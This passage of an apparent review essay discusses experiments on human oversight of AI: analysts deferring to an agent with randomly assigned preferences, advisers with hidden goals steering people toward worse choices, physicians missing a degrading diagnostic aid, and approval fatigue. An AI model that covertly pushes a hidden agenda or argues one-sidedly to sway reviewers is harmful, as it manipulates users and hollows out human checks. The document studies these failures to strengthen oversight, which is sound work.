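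On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Assuming nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, about 72% of the decisions would have changed if the coin flip had gone the other way. The other 28% would have stayed the same, and half of those matched the agent's option by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of agreement.

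KIberblick reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. Few of these switches were ordinary changes of mind, because disagreement from the agent made a switch 53 percentage points more likely than agreement did.

The agent's preference had a weaker effect on the final recommendation, shifting it by an estimated 17 points (p = 0.069, above the usual cutoff of 0.05). The agent may also have affected how often analysts made a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate, but this effect was uncertain too (23 points, p = 0.11).

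But the agent could affect the recommendation without arguing for it, because the earlier choices determined what the analysis would show. The four coin flips for the analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. That is a difference of only about ten analysts, and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. They also registered their main analysis plan only after 17 people had started, a weakness that could hardly explain an effect of 72 points.

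### What the analysts remembered

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None of them suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences, according to KIberblick, and those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

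Not mentioning the agent isn't necessarily dishonest, since people justifying a method usually give the reasons for it rather than say who thought of them. Still, a manager who read these justifications would have been unlikely to notice the agent's influence.

People also overlook influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. Experienced estate agents followed these prices as much as students did. The students admitted it, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

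### Persuasion or deference

Following the agent wasn't a mistake in this trial, since both options were defensible, whereas raters in the fact-checking study accepted wrong verdicts. One could therefore object that the analysts were persuaded by good arguments, as they might have been by a colleague's, rather than deferring to the agent.

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". KIberblick reports that the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the decisions. Going along seems the better explanation for some of these, but an analyst who says nothing may also have found the argument convincing. A follow-up trial could help settle this by having the agent give the best argument for each option before naming its favourite. If analysts still chose the favourite most of the time, one-sided arguments couldn't be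 the main explanation.

Whether the agent persuaded the analysts matters less for oversight, because even those it persuaded had often heard the case for only one option, and that option had been chosen at random. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and it rarely explained why a competent person might choose differently.

Suppose half of the analysts would choose each option if they worked alone. Then 50 of 100 decisions would match the agent's preference anyway, but in the trial 86 did. So when an analyst approves the agent's choice, there is only a 58% chance (50/86) that they would have made the same choice alone. The chance was 50% before they approved it, so their approval adds hardly any independent support.

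The problem gets worse when many teams use the same model. In test runs without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options 91% of the time. If experts again split evenly on the four analytical decisions, two analysts working alone would make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If both had agents with the same preferences and followed them 86% of the time, all four choices would match 33% of the time. Readers could think the matching analyses confirm each other. The 33% may be too high, because an agent with no instructions to take a side might argue less firmly. But ITHome reports that the researchers also warn of a false consensus, including in AI safety reviews.

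The agents also brought a large benefit. ITHome reports serious flaws in the method or code of 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. The coin flips decided what the agents favoured, not who had an agent, so the groups with and without AI may have differed in other ways.

How people use an agent also seems to matter. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but finished less. This is a correlation in a small group, but it suggests that an agent can reduce errors overall while people who delegate too much to it still end up with errors they can't see.

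The researchers acknowledge several limits of the trial. It used a single task with artificial data and an agent explicitly instructed to take sides. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and people working in their own field might have firmer opinions. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience in analysis. More experience, more education and lower trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the effect, but with only 50 analysts the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

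An AI adviser can also steer people towards a clearly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or what to do after a fight with a friend. The researchers designed one of four options to be the best. Advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. More than three quarters of the participants still called these advisers helpful.

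### Physicians with a failing aid

When a task has right answers, researchers can measure the harm of following a model. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI aid stops working. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but had edited its recommendations to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

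The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them classified each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers didn't decline significantly. There was no complementarity in any block. In the first block, physicians with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than physicians without it.

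Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned the decline on their own after the experiment, and only 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

Having physicians make their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't help either. In the last block, their final accuracy was 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the recommendation first. Those who judged first had often been right and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Schlicker and colleagues had expected judging first to help, because earlier research suggested that it makes people think for themselves.

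The physicians' confidence in their own first answers dropped before their trust in the AI did. The researchers tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led them to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. They got no feedback on which answers were right, so they could not easily find out that the AI was the one failing.

The physicians' first answers could have exposed the failure to someone else. If physicians are right 80% of the time on their own, and their errors are independent of the AI's, they would disagree with the AI on 26% of the recordings in the first block, then on 44%, 50% and 80% in later blocks. A hospital that counted disagreements across many physicians would see this rise even if no individual physician did. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than a physician under time pressure.

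The experiment was artificial in that the AI got worse quickly and in the same order for everyone, and the physicians had almost no other information about the patients. The researchers can't separate the effect of the AI's errors from that of the mismatched pictures in the last block. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the drop, since unassisted accuracy held up. Real malfunctions are often more gradual, which could make them even harder to notice.

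Training and skill don't reliably protect people from a faulty aid. NEJM Clinician reports on a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with deliberate errors in its advice had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than those who could consult an error-free version. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it doesn't show whether the course helped. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

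### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

These experiments were short, but people who supervise agents may do so for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. One reason is approval fatigue. If an agent keeps asking for permission and almost every request is fine, people stop reading the requests closely. The other is loss of skill, because people who only approve work get less practice at doing it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. As a system becomes more capable, its operator becomes less prepared for the rare occasions when it fails.

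The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the evidence for its claims varies in strength. The growing amount of work to review is well documented at one company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half of the working week. This shows that people can't review everything carefully, but not how many errors they miss. For approval fatigue itself, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on developers' reports about their own attention.

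The best evidence for loss of skill comes from medicine. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* describes a study of 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. After doctors got used to working with AI, their detection rate without it was six percentage points lower. But the study was observational, and the number of procedures had also risen, so tiredness may explain some of the drop. ThePrint cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, but the survey didn't measure their skills.

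Mitchell and colleagues also expect fatigue to make training on flawed approval worse, because tired people approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries. The experiment with time-limited reviewers makes this plausible, but it didn't test people who supervise agents for months.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. People also need feedback to adapt, and someone who approves a harmful action may not find out about the harm for a long time, if ever.

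### Ways to keep the check independent

Agents could ask for approval less often. If they asked 12 times a day instead of 120, a reviewer with an hour a day could spend five minutes on each request instead of 30 seconds. Organisations can let agents take harmless actions without approval, have software check whatever doesn't need judgement, and group related actions into one review. This is probably the easiest remedy to adopt, but someone has to decide which requests to keep. The choices in the analysts' trial, such as measuring yield per hectare, would be easy to leave out because they don't delete files or spend money. Agents should also flag choices that could change the conclusion. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the expert's view first.

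Planting known errors in an agent's work is the most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors. Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop is not a control* that executives shouldn't count human review as a safeguard unless they can show that their reviewers catch errors. A small test gives only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 36% to 81%. Planted errors may also differ from real ones, as they did in the training of CriticGPT. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any measure of their performance can become a target.

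An organisation could test how much an agent sways its experts by repeating the analysts' trial on practice tasks, flipping a coin to decide which of two defensible options the agent favours. Planted errors can't test this, because neither option is wrong. If the experts chose the agent's option about 86% of the time, the organisation could learn little from their approval about what they would have decided alone.

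Mitchell and colleagues also recommend having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's. They expect this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The physicians' results are evidence against relying on it for that purpose, and the analysts often switched to the agent's choice too. The recorded judgements are still useful if the organisation combines a person's first answer with the model's, as the routing studies did, or investigates when the two begin to disagree more often. If it only wants to monitor disagreement, people could record a first judgement for just a random sample of items, which would take much less of their time.

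Regular practice without AI is a reasonable response to loss of skill, but nobody yet knows how much practice the people who supervise agents would need. Practising on real work can also have drawbacks, since the analyses done without AI took longer and had far more serious flaws. People could instead practise on old cases with known answers. The organisation would then also learn how accurate they are on their own, and so whether working with the AI makes them more or less accurate.
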